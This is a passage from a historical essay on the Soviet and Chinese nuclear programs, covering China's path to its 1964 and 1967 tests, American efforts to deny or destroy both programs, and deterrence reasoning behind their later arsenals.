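The Central Committee had already begun to shift resources to the nuclear ministry. On 16 July 1961 it ordered the ministry to narrow its activities and gave it 86 senior scientific and technical staff, 14 directors and party secretaries from factories and mines, and an experienced team of shaft miners. It also assigned a Beijing hospital to treat the ministry's patients and classed all its freight as military transport.

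The doubters did get a review that autumn, when General Zhang Aiping, a deputy chief of the general staff, inspected the program. He reported in November that China could test a bomb in 1964, but only if ministries outside the nuclear industry delivered the equipment and materials the program still lacked.

It is hard to know how close the program came to stopping. Zhao describes the opposition among officials as widespread, and says that state media now celebrate the leaders who overrode it. Later accounts therefore tend to treat the critics as an obstacle that the heroes overcame, but Li Xuge, Zhang Aiping's assistant, said that the critics did have a case.

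These years are the hardest test of the discouragement effect in either country's history. China had become poorer and had lost its only helper, while the American stockpile had passed 20,000 warheads. In the contest model, the first two changes make it harder for the follower to compete, so China should have been more likely to drop out. Instead, its leaders cut back other parts of the program and concentrated on the bomb.

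By 1961, however, China had already paid for much of the equipment and training, so its leaders were weighing only the cost of finishing. A government that would never have entered the race at the full price might still have paid the remainder. The break with Moscow may also have made quitting look worse, since without a bomb China would have had to rely on a protector it no longer trusted.

The critics objected that China was poor and needed other weapons more urgently. They do not seem to have argued that the United States was too far ahead. On the other side, Nie's report of July 1960 defended self-reliance mainly as a way to avoid foreign control, and the foreign power he had in mind was the Soviet Union. If fear of domination kept China going in these years, it was partly fear of the Soviets, who were its allies. The size of the American lead seems to have mattered little to either side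 of the debate, perhaps because a Chinese bomb would be valuable however many the Americans had.

### Zhou's commission

Zhang Aiping had found that the program depended on ministries it did not control. In November 1962 the party leadership responded by creating a Central Special Commission under Zhou. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Hui Zhang, 2024) lists its other members as seven vice premiers and seven ministers. Because so many ministers were on the commission, Zhou could settle in one meeting what the nuclear ministry previously had to negotiate with each supplier. Mao approved the plan with a note telling everyone to cooperate.

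Mao's commission resembled Stalin's Special Committee of 1945, but it worked under the premier, who already coordinated the economy, whereas Stalin had put a police chief in charge.

Nie managed the scientists more gently than Beria had. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* attributes much of the program's success to his respect for their professional judgment, which he wrote into the Fourteen Articles on Scientific Work. It also quotes John Lewis and Xue Litai, whose *China Builds the Bomb* (1988) is the standard history in English. They credit Nie with "much of the genius" behind an organization that survived two decades of political upheaval.

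The same article's claim that China's leaders set no arbitrary deadlines is hard to reconcile with what happened after the first test. When the nuclear minister, Liu Jie, told Zhou in November 1964 that a hydrogen bomb would take three to five years, Zhou replied that five was too many. Mao soon complained that even three was too slow.

### What the program cost

*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* puts the program's total cost at about 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices, more than a third of that year's state budget. But the government spread the cost over about ten years. State spending from 1955 through 1964 was roughly 380 billion yuan according to official Chinese statistics, so the program's share was a little under 3 percent. That figure is approximate because the annual budgets are in each year's prices, and planners set many of those prices themselves.

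By this measure China could afford the bomb even in the famine, which makes its decision to continue less surprising. But the program also needed experienced engineers, precision instruments and reliable electricity, which were all in very short supply and scarcer than money. The program also took a much larger share of China's research than of its budget. Zhao reports that from 1965 to 1979 it took more than half of the country's spending on defense research and development.

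The bomb program did not cause the famine, during which the state even exported grain. But in 1961 China began buying large amounts of wheat abroad, so by then money spent on the bomb could have bought food. By continuing to pay for the bomb, China's leaders accepted that some people who might have eaten would go hungry.

### The tests of 1964 and 1967

The Lanzhou plant produced its first bomb-grade uranium in January 1964. In April the commission put Zhang Aiping in charge of preparing a test, reporting directly to Zhou. Party leaders controlled the preparations closely, according to an excerpt from Taylor Fravel's *Active Defense* (2019) in ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*. Zhou had a special telephone line to the test site and made up code words for the calls, including "Miss Qiu" for the bomb and her dressing table for the tower. Only eight people were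 to know the date of the test.

In September the commission could not agree whether to test in October or wait until spring. Zhou's letter to Mao also mentioned postponing the test longer for strategic reasons, to coordinate it with the building of new bases and missiles. Mao chose October, saying, "Since it will scare people, let's do it earlier."

The bomb exploded at 3 p.m. on 16 October 1964, on a 102-meter tower at Lop Nur in the Xinjiang desert, with a yield of about 22 kilotons. Khrushchev had fallen from power two days before. The test came nine years and nine months after Mao and his colleagues approved the program, and about three years earlier than the date Zhou had given after the Soviet letter. In its announcement, the government said it had built the bomb to oppose American nuclear blackmail and would never be the first to use nuclear weapons.

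Work on a hydrogen bomb was already under way. Hui Zhang, whose articles and 2025 book draw on memoirs by Chinese weapons scientists, dates its start to December 1960, in the middle of the famine. The nuclear ministry set up a separate theoretical group, which grew to nearly 40 people, to avoid distracting the atomic bomb's designers. The commitment was small, but it shows that the program's managers were planning beyond a first explosion when they still had no fissile material. The Arms Control Association's *September 2026 Books of Note* (2026) says that such memoirs have allowed Zhang to revise the standard accounts, but the scientists who wrote them had reason to be proud of their work and may have described it favorably.

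China tested the principle of a hydrogen bomb on 28 December 1966 and a full-scale bomb on 17 June 1967. According to Fravel, the leadership had planned on 1967 since soon after the first atomic test. Hui Zhang reports that in February 1965 the nuclear ministry set its target for 1968. The full-scale test was therefore on schedule by Fravel's account and early by Zhang's. China took two years and eight months to get from its first atomic explosion to a full-scale hydrogen bomb. The United States took more than seven years, and the Soviet Union took either four or just over six, depending on which test one counts as its first hydrogen bomb.

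### How much China owed to Soviet aid

Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without its nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues instead that the program did not depend on Soviet aid. It relies on Liu and Liu, who found that China was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the aid stopped.

That finding shows that China could finish the bomb without the Soviet Union, but not that it could have come as far as it did by 1960 alone, because its program was then largely following a course that Soviet engineers had laid out. The article's main example, that Moscow never handed over the initial designs for the research reactor, has the same weakness, since Soviet specialists supervised the construction and China had a working reactor by 1958.

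China's two routes to fissile material give a rough measure of how much Soviet equipment helped. Soviet engineers had been installing equipment at Lanzhou before they left, and the plant made the uranium for the 1964 bomb. The plutonium complex at Jiuquan was much less advanced, and China did not use plutonium in a test until December 1968. That four-year gap overstates the effect of the Soviet equipment, because some of it came from Chinese leaders keeping resources from Jiuquan to finish Lanzhou. But if both plants had been as far behind as Jiuquan was in 1960, a test in 1964 would have been very unlikely.

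The Soviet Union helped China less with the bomb's design. Soviet lecturers had explained the general principles, but the Soviet Union never sent the blueprints. The Nuclear Museum reports that the physicist Qian Sanqiang spent the summer of 1959 in East Germany going over the design of the Nagasaki bomb with Klaus Fuchs, who had just left a British prison. If this is true, China had another source of foreign help, but its own scientists still had to design a bomb that used uranium instead of plutonium.

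Soviet knowledge may even have slowed China's work on the hydrogen bomb. Chinese researchers began with a Soviet design from 1953, though Hui Zhang could not establish how they had obtained it. They spent about a year on it before concluding that it could not lead to a hydrogen bomb, and some of them returned to it in 1965, again without success.

Soviet aid therefore probably saved China several years, mostly by providing trained people and the beginnings of an industry. In the contest model, it lowered the follower's cost of effort, as espionage had for Stalin. That makes China's persistence up to 1960 weaker evidence that fear can overcome a large disadvantage, because the world's second most powerful country was helping China during those years.

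## American efforts to stop both programs

Stolen plans made it easier for the Soviet Union to build a bomb, and Soviet aid did the same for China, while American governments tried to make it harder or impossible. From 1945 to 1949, the United States bought up uranium, restricted exports and proposed international control of atomic energy, and some people called for war with the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. From 1961 to 1964, under Presidents John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, officials studied how to destroy China's nuclear plants. Neither effort prevented a nuclear test, and no president ordered an attack.

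### Buying up uranium

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, began trying to corner the uranium market before the first atomic bomb was built. In 1944 the United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy uranium and thorium, another metal from which a reactor can make fissile material. A secret survey gathered information on deposits in more than fifty countries, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). The Manhattan Project paid the money into Groves's personal bank account to hide the spending from Congress. Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program* puts his deposits for the Trust at $37.5 million by 1947.

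The Trust's most important supplier was the Belgian Congo. The letter in the State Department's *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs* describes a contract for ore containing about 1,560 metric tons of uranium oxide. That ore contained roughly three-quarters as much uranium as all the mines under Soviet control had produced by mid-1949.

In a December 1945 letter to the head of the committee that supervised this buying, Groves estimated that the Trust's member nations controlled 97 percent of the output of countries then producing uranium. The museum mistakenly describes this as 97 percent of the world's ore. Groves thought the Trust nations controlled only 35 percent of the large, low-grade deposits that a country might develop over ten years or more if it ignored the cost. He placed the rest in the Soviet Union and Argentina. He wrote that the Soviet Union probably could not use its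 ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded." Less than eight weeks later, Stalin told Kurchatov not to look for cheap methods.

Groves also assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. Zavenyagin's search party had brought 100 metric tons of uranium out of Germany that same year, so by Groves's estimate the Soviet Union already had enough to begin.

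American, British and Canadian officials discussed his findings that month. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, Groves told them there was no evidence of high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and they approved a policy of seeking exclusive control of all deposits worldwide. Groves was right about the ore, but Soviet miners used low-grade ore instead, and the Trust could not buy out mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which the Red Army controlled.

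Denying the Soviet Union uranium probably still delayed its first test. Physics Today reports that the Soviet Union had found no promising uranium deposits when Germany invaded in 1941, and that the shortage was still severe in 1945. If Stalin could have bought Congolese ore, Kurchatov might have started his first reactor sooner. But the delay cannot have been very long, because the Soviet Union also had to build its plutonium plant.

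### Export controls that came too late

The United States and its allies completed the framework for the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in November 1949. It began work on 1 January 1950, four months after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* and Mastanduno both give these dates for CoCom. Some accounts credit the West with an earlier embargo on equipment. Steury writes that CoCom restricted anything useful for producing uranium after April 1946, but the committee did not exist then.

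American controls began only slightly earlier. Bertsch dates the decision to use export controls against the Communist bloc to December 1947. From 1 March 1948, exporters needed a separate license for every shipment to the Soviet Union. In the State Department's *Memorandum Prepared in the Department of Commerce*, officials admitted that they could not stop other countries from re-exporting American goods. Britain had also agreed to sell Moscow materials that Washington did not want Americans to sell. The officials also lacked firm control over unclassified technical data. The Soviet plutonium reactor in the Urals reached full power in June 1948.

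On 17 March 1948, CIA analysts reported that shortages of laboratory equipment were holding back Soviet atomic plants. Steury says the analysts based this largely on the belief that export controls were working. The full American licensing system had started only sixteen days earlier, and the allied one did not start for nearly two more years.

### The Baruch Plan

Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, saw no alternative to the Trust's policy until the powers reached some wider agreement. In Moscow in December 1945, Byrnes won Soviet support for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Soviet negotiators insisted that it report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto. The veto only let Moscow block decisions, so a history from Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, overstates its effect in describing this demand as a way to assure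 Soviet control.

In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, published a report that became the basis of an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The committee's advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, argued that inspection alone would fail because a state could use the same mines and reactors for power or for bombs. They therefore wanted an international authority to own the mines and run the dangerous plants itself. If a government then seized a plant or started its own, other countries would know that it intended to build bombs.

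Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. Baruch added a demand that violators face certain punishment, which no country could veto. Acheson objected that this would add nothing to the treaty and would make the Soviets much less likely to accept it. Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946, and Gromyko replied five days later with a very different one.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
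|---|---|---|
| Existing bombs | The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock after a control system was working | Every state would destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Mines and plants | An international authority would own or manage everything dangerous | Each state would keep its own |
| Enforcement | International inspectors would have access to every country | Each government would pass laws against violations within six months |
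| Veto | No state could use it to protect a violator | The permanent members of the Security Council would keep it |

Soviet leaders had good reason to think the American plan would freeze the American lead. The authority it proposed would begin by surveying the world's uranium, so its inspectors would see Soviet mines and plants while the United States still had its bombs. Washington would have a large say in when controls were good enough for it to disarm. Most United Nations members then sided with the United States, so Moscow could expect to lose votes in the authority, including votes on where to build reactors. Even after the United States disarmed, its scientists would know how to make a bomb, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop before making one.

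The Soviet proposal would have required the United States to give up its only atomic advantage within three months and then trust Stalin's police to enforce a Soviet law against making bombs. In June 1947 Gromyko offered periodic international inspections, but governments would still have owned the atomic plants.

Neither government slowed its own program while it negotiated. In the month that Gromyko proposed a ban, the Soviet government ordered its design bureau to have a bomb ready by January 1948. The United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946. Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. The commission approved the American plan in December, ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The commission suspended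 its work in July 1949, a month before the Soviet test.

A plan without Baruch's additions would have been harder for Stalin to reject in public, but it probably would not have stopped his program, since Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever Truman offered. Stalin could also hardly have accepted any plan that began with foreigners inspecting his mines, because secrecy was protecting his unfinished program.

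### Calls for preventive war

In a January 1946 memorandum, Groves also argued that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's ability to make them before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war to make Moscow accept international control. In January 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told the House of Commons that the best hope of avoiding war was to force a settlement before the Soviet Union had the bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann favored attacking soon. No agency seems to have formally proposed preventive war to Truman during the American monopoly, so these views had little effect on policy.

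American war plans show how hard such a war would have been to win. A 1948 plan called for dropping 50 bombs on 20 Soviet cities, which would have taken every bomb the United States had at the end of that year. Early that year the Air Force had only about 30 bombers that could carry atomic bombs. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a larger attack, with 133 bombs on 70 cities. It concluded that the bombs could kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender or prevent the Red Army from advancing into Western Europe and the Middle East.

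The Harmon committee assumed that the attack would go as planned, so its findings imply that even a successful attack would have started a long war. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. Before the Soviet Union had a bomb, its ability to retaliate against Western Europe protected it from an American attack.

A smaller preventive strike on the nuclear plants would have avoided burning cities, but the Americans did not know enough about the plants to attack them. Most were deep inside the country, and the Soviet Union eventually built its nuclear facilities in ten closed cities, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*. CIA analysts had dismissed the evidence of large plutonium reactors, so they probably could not have told bomber crews where the reactors were. They had also mistakenly forecast that the first Soviet bomb would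 come in 1953, which made a decision about a strike seem less urgent.

Truman had moral objections as well. In July 1948 he told advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. In September 1950 he publicly rejected preventive war, calling it a weapon of dictators. A few months earlier NSC-68, a policy paper by State and Defense Department officials, had argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and would probably not make the Soviet leaders give in. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb by then, but the military argument had been at least as strong before that test, when the United States had fewer weapons.

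### Looking for China's plants

By 1961 the United States had enough bombs and bombers, but it still knew little about its target, the Chinese nuclear program. American intelligence had photographed the enrichment plant at Lanzhou in September 1959, and satellites began to cover China in August 1960. Pilots from Taiwan also flew American U-2 spy planes over the mainland. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to reconstruct this intelligence effort and the debate over what to do with its results.

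CIA analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, as every other country's had. In March 1963 a U-2 photographed a heavily guarded uranium-processing plant at Baotou, in northern China, which the analysts mistook for a plutonium reactor, partly because it looked like a French one. They also concluded that Lanzhou had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 enrichment stages a bomb would require, when it was a few months away from producing enough uranium for one. The CIA did not know that scientists at an institute southwest of Beijing were making the uranium gas Lanzhou needed.

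Planners of a preventive strike in 1963 would therefore have overestimated Baotou's importance. Baotou supplied material for enrichment, so destroying it would have hurt the program, but it might not have stopped the first bomb. Destroying Lanzhou would have done far more damage, because no other Chinese plant could have produced the material for a bomb by 1964.

In August 1964 a satellite photographed a tower at Lop Nur. American analysts recognized a test site that could be ready within two months, but they thought China would not have enough plutonium for a test until 1965. Chinese workers had assembled the first device, including its uranium core, on 19 August, a week before the analysts issued this estimate. American scientists learned that the bomb had contained uranium only when they examined debris from the October test.

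### Kennedy's options

Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb might be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 he told the National Security Council that the main purpose of test-ban talks with Moscow was to "halt or delay" the Chinese program. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA's director that Kennedy considered a nuclear China intolerable and wanted to be ready to act.

That April, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon a study of ways to make China join a test ban. Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC-68 and was now an assistant secretary of defense, had asked for it. The options included diplomatic pressure, sabotage, a blockade, an invasion by Chiang Kai-shek's forces, conventional air strikes and an attack with one tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, a famously aggressive bomber commander, signed the covering note. He called open military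 force "unrealistic" because China might retaliate, the war might spread, and China might break any agreement it signed under pressure. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether China gave in or the conflict escalated.

Kennedy's advisers therefore sought Soviet help. In May Bundy proposed a private discussion to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, but Dobrynin turned to American plans for a NATO missile force in which West Germany would share. Kennedy considered giving up that force in exchange for Soviet help, but Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, objected because the allies were too deeply involved. William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, said at a White House meeting on 21 June that with Soviet help the Chinese could be handled, even if it took "an accidental drop on their facilities," according to a record that Burr published.

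On 15 July 1963 Kennedy instructed Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate the test ban, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. He denied that a nuclear China would threaten the Soviet Union and predicted that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb. He also refused to isolate Beijing while France stayed outside the test ban.

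Khrushchev had stopped helping China build a bomb, but he had reason not to help the Americans destroy its nuclear plants. A Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow. If word of a joint attack on a fellow Communist state had leaked, he would have lost standing with Communist parties abroad, and perhaps with his own colleagues.

On 31 July a Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to destroy China's nuclear plants with conventional bombs. The Chiefs finished one in December, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead. In September Chiang Kai-shek's son, Chiang Ching-kuo, asked in Washington for aircraft and technical help to land commandos. Kennedy doubted that several hundred men could fly as far as Baotou without being shot down, and he did not want to repeat the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961. His officials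 still agreed to study the idea jointly with Taiwan.

Historians disagree about how seriously the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear facilities. Bundy later called it "talk, not serious planning or real intent." Burr and Richelson show that he understated it. That autumn, a Taiwanese pilot tried to fly over Baotou with an infrared camera to find out whether the supposed reactor was running and would spread radiation if bombed. But officials can order plans and reconnaissance without intending to attack, and no published document shows that Kennedy approved a strike before his assassination in November 1963.

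### Robert Johnson's studies

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's policy planning staff, studied how much harm a Chinese bomb would do. He completed a draft of more than 200 pages in mid-1963 and a shorter version that October, with help from the Pentagon and the CIA. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia for the indefinite future, because American weapons could devastate China, which would be unable to strike the United States. He therefore thought China was very unlikely to use a nuclear weapon first unless its own territory was under serious attack. He expected China to want the bomb mainly as a deterrent and to keep avoiding large risks.

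The political effects worried him more. China's neighbors might become more willing to accommodate Beijing, and India or Japan might want bombs of their own. He thought the United States could deal with this by reassuring its allies and keeping enough conventional forces in Asia.

In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, on direct action against the plants. He examined four methods and found a serious problem with each.

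| Method | Main problem |
|---|---|
| American air attack with conventional bombs | It would take too many flights to destroy the targets completely |
| Air attack by Taiwan | Taiwan lacked the aircraft, and the United States could not hide its help |
| Sabotage by agents in China | The United States had no suitable agents there |
| Parachuting in a 100-man team from Taiwan | The team could do great damage but not destroy a plant completely |

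Even a successful attack would delay China's program by only about four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with better air defenses, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. The attackers might also miss a plant they did not know about. In a passage of the study that Burr released, Johnson asked how the world would react to a "half-finished U.S. effort" if China then went on making bombs. He also expected Beijing to portray the attack as an attempt to keep non-white countries militarily inferior.

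Johnson saw advantages in an attack, which would remove India's most immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. He thought a secret operation was the most politically feasible choice if the United States could conceal its role. But he wanted to reserve even that for a case of open Chinese aggression, because he did not think a Chinese bomb was dangerous enough to justify high military risks or serious political damage.

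Several officials thought Johnson was too calm. Bundy complained that a summary of Johnson's work played down the political consequences. George Rathjens of the arms control agency argued that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States much more than China. In October 1964 a Pentagon office warned that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might put 100 million American lives at risk. These critics were looking further ahead than Johnson. His claim that China could not strike back was true in 1964, but it would hold only until China had long-range missiles.

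### The decision of September 1964

On 15 September 1964 Rusk, Bundy, CIA director John McCone and defense secretary Robert McNamara met to settle the question. They preferred letting China test a bomb to taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action," but they would consider attacking the plants if war broke out for some other reason. They also wanted Rusk to ask Moscow again about a joint warning or even joint preventive action. President Johnson approved all this the same day.

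Ten days later Bundy repeated the request to Dobrynin, who took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it did not matter to either superpower. On 29 September Rusk had the State Department announce that a test might come soon, so that the test would cause less alarm. After the test, only Taiwan came close to panic. Chiang Kai-shek demanded an attack, which Washington refused to support.

The Diplomat lists six reasons for American restraint, including weak intelligence, the short delay a strike would cause and the size of China's army. The president was also running for reelection as the peace candidate against Barry Goldwater, and he did not want the conflict in Vietnam to become a war with China. The election does not fully explain his restraint, since he approved the approach to Moscow a few weeks before the vote and still did not attack China after he won. By September, bombing Lanzhou would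 also have come too late to stop the first test.

Robert Johnson's judgment that the bomb would change little was probably the most important reason the United States did not attack China's nuclear program. The problems with targets, escalation and delay weighed against a strike, but governments sometimes accept such drawbacks to remove a danger they consider intolerable. Robert Komer, on Bundy's staff, wrote in November 1963 that the United States had less incentive to attack if China was going to remain cautious. It is less clear that the studies themselves persuaded the president. Rusk sent him a short summary in the spring of 1964, but no record shows what he thought of it.

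### What Moscow and Beijing could expect

Fear of a preventive strike should discourage a follower from competing, because the follower can avoid the strike by quitting. This differs from the loser penalty in the contest model, which keeps a state competing because quitting does not avoid it.

The threat of attack discourages a state less if it can rebuild. If a state sees an even chance that an attack will permanently end its program after it has spent all the money, the bomb must be worth at least twice its cost to justify the program. If the state can instead rebuild for half the original cost, its expected cost rises by only a quarter, apart from the harm of the delay. Robert Johnson expected China to rebuild, so China might have continued even if it had thought a strike quite likely.

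Stalin's demobilization and his remarks to Gomułka suggest that he thought an attack unlikely. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *International History of the Atomic Monopoly* points out that he also knew much more about the American program than Washington knew about his. Groves wanted his uranium estimates kept secret even from American citizens, but the committee that received them kept one of its two master sets of papers for its British secretary, who from 1947 was the Soviet agent Donald Maclean. Maclean's reports could have shown Stalin how few bombs the Americans were able to make. The information Stalin had gave him reason to expect American restraint, though no published document shows that he reasoned this way.

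Chinese leaders had more warning. At a press conference on 1 August 1963, Kennedy called the prospect of a nuclear China "menacing" and said he would like to take steps to make it less likely. That autumn the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the president's inner circle had agreed in principle to stop China by any means, and that a few small explosions would be enough. American spy planes were also flying over China's nuclear plants. But there is little evidence that Beijing knew about the secret American approaches to Moscow or about the Pentagon's plans.

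Public threats of this kind came too late to affect the 1961 decision to continue, and they did not lead Mao to postpone the test when he had the choice in September 1964. He had believed since the 1950s that the Americans used the bomb mainly to frighten people, and this time he was right that they would not attack. He may, however, have expected an attack and thought testing early was safer than waiting.

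Secrecy protected both programs, the Soviet one more completely. China's sites were far inland and far apart, which made simultaneous attacks difficult. But this dispersal gave limited protection, because in 1963 the program still depended on the Lanzhou plant for its first bomb. Lanzhou was protected because American analysts did not think it was important.

Soviet military power also protected both programs. In the 1940s the Red Army could have retaliated in Western Europe for an American attack. In the 1960s Khrushchev's quarrel with Mao made the Soviet nuclear umbrella over China doubtful. China no longer trusted the Soviet Union, and Washington was seeking Soviet help against China, but American planners still could not be sure Khrushchev would stand aside if they bombed it.

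The United States was far better able to attack in 1964 than in 1949, when its stockpile was a tiny fraction of its 1964 size. But the same superiority made an attack seem less necessary, because American officials believed they could deter a small Chinese force. The very large American lead therefore gave China some protection, which depended on the American belief that China would remain far behind even after it had the bomb.

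## What the two states built after their first tests

After their first tests, the Soviet Union tried to catch up with the United States in number of weapons and passed it in the late 1970s, while China built a couple of hundred and then added very few for a generation. Neither could still be the first to get the bomb, so their later arsenals are evidence on whether the competition had only one winner.

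### Why a few bombs can deter thousands

Leaders thinking of attacking a nuclear-armed state have to weigh what they would gain against the cities they might lose. That loss depends on how many of the defender's weapons would survive the attack and reach their targets. Owning thousands of bombs helps the attacker only if it can use them to destroy the defender's bombs before the defender can launch them.

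A small force does fairly well in this situation. Suppose each of the defender's bombs has one chance in ten of surviving a first strike and reaching a city. The chance that at least one gets through is 41 percent with 5 bombs, 88 percent with 20, and more than 99 percent with 50, so another thousand would add almost nothing. If the attacker gets better at finding the bombs and each one's chance falls to one in fifty, the defender needs a little over 100 to get back to 88 percent. These figures optimistically assume that each bomb's fate is independent of the others', when destroying a few headquarters or radio links could disable many bombs at once.

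Assured retaliation means having a force just large enough that some weapons would survive an attack and the state could fire them back. A smaller force may still deter an attack. Wu argues in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that China relied on "first strike uncertainty," an attacker's doubt that it could destroy every Chinese weapon. He adds that the doubt must be large enough to deter an attack.

Some American analysts expected even a small Chinese force to restrain the United States. In a 1963 study that the Nautilus Institute obtained through a freedom-of-information request, B. F. Jaeger and M. Weiner warned that Chinese nuclear weapons could put political pressure on Washington to limit its response in a war.

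### Buying a deterrent

The value of finishing second is what a state gains from acquiring the weapon even though a rival had it first. If that value was high, the Soviet and Chinese programs have a simpler explanation than fear overcoming the discouragement of being behind. On this explanation, the two states wanted a deterrent, which was useful to them even though the United States had the weapon first.

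Let H be the harm a state would suffer if a rival attacked or coerced it, d the amount by which having the bomb lowers the chance of that harm, and C the cost of the program. The state builds if

d × H > C.

If the harm is 300 and the bomb cuts its probability from 40 percent to 10 percent, the deterrent is worth 90, and the state should build it at any cost below that. Any prestige the bomb brings adds to its value. The rival's wealth and spending are not in the formula, and its arsenal matters only if it makes the state's bombs easier to destroy, which lowers d. In the single-winner contest, by contrast, the follower gets nothing unless it outspends the leader, so a rich enough leader can drive it out.

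Fear matters in both explanations, since a state that expected no harm would have nothing to deter. If the harm in the example were 100, the deterrent would be worth only 30, and a state facing a cost of 60 would not build it. But the deterrent explanation usually requires much less fear, only enough to make the bomb worth its price. The follower's fear does not have to exceed the leader's or make up for the follower's smaller resources. China's program took a small share of state spending, so a moderate fear of American coercion could have been enough.

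The two explanations also predict different arsenals. If a state believes only the leader wins, it should try to match the leader or give up, whereas a state that wants a deterrent should build until it expects enough of its weapons to survive an attack, then slow down.

### The two arsenals

The figures through 2015 come from *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, a table on the Atomic Archive website. Those for 2025 come from Our World in Data's *Which countries have nuclear weapons, and how many?*

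| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 0 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,144 | 5 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,235 | 180 |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 38,582 | 222 |
| 1995 | 10,904 | 18,179 | 234 |
| 2005 | 8,360 | 7,000 | 235 |
| 2015 | 4,571 | 4,500 | 260 |
| 2025 | 3,700 | 4,299 | 600 |

Estimates of China's arsenal are rough. Fravel and Medeiros's *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010) gives at most 151 warheads for 1985, while CNDP lists 425. CNDP's compilers halved their estimate for China in 2006 because of new information. By either count, China's arsenal in 1985 was tiny beside those of the superpowers.

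Soviet physicists began work on a hydrogen bomb in 1948, before they had tested an atomic one. They tested a partly thermonuclear device in August 1953 and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Hydrogen bombs also suit a small deterrent, because each weapon has to do more damage when few are likely to survive. The Soviet program therefore doesn't show that Soviet leaders were racing to be first. Keesing (1963), in *The Communist Chinese Threat*, a study for the Pentagon, noted that early Chinese missiles would be so inaccurate that they would need hydrogen warheads even against airfields.

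The number of Soviet warheads is much harder to explain as a deterrent, because a state that only wanted to be sure of retaliating would need far fewer. By CNDP's count, the Soviet stockpile passed the American one in 1978 and peaked at 45,000 in 1986. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that the Soviet Union and Russia produced some 55,000 warheads, about ninety times China's 610.

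Soviet military doctrine accounts for some of the excess. In the early 1960s, according to Fravel and Medeiros, the Soviet Union planned to use nuclear weapons first to make up for the poor quality of its infantry. By the 1980s its planners believed that a nuclear war could be won and that numbers mattered. The size of the enemy's arsenal matters a great deal to a state that plans to fight a nuclear war, so Soviet leaders had a reason to race even if they had at first wanted only a deterrent.

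The discouragement effect did not stop them either, although the Soviet economy was always much smaller than the American one. But catching up became easier for the Soviet Union after the American warhead total peaked in the mid-1960s. By 1978 that total had fallen by more than a fifth. The United States had apparently decided that it had enough warheads and put its effort into better missiles and submarines, which a count of warheads does not measure.

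### The vulnerable years

A new nuclear force protects its owner least while it is small, because an enemy might destroy all of it. For the Soviet Union this period lasted until roughly the mid-1960s. It first tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, but in September 1961 American intelligence estimated that it had only 10 to 25 launchers. During this period it could threaten Western Europe with the Red Army and shorter-range nuclear weapons. By the end of the 1960s it had more than a thousand intercontinental missile launchers, many of them in hardened silos, as well as missile submarines, and American planners could no longer expect to destroy them all.

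China's force was vulnerable for much longer. Fravel and Medeiros estimate that China had about 75 warheads ten years after its first test. Crews kept most of the missiles in caves and had to roll them out, stand them up and fuel them before firing. China did not deploy a missile that could reach Moscow or Washington until 1981, and it had only four by 1992. Its one missile submarine made no patrols before its refit in the mid-1990s. China also had no system to warn of incoming missiles. According to Wu, the superpowers did not begin to think China could retaliate until the mid-1970s, after it deployed the medium-range DF-3 missile, and Chinese leaders were not confident that it could until the mid-1980s.

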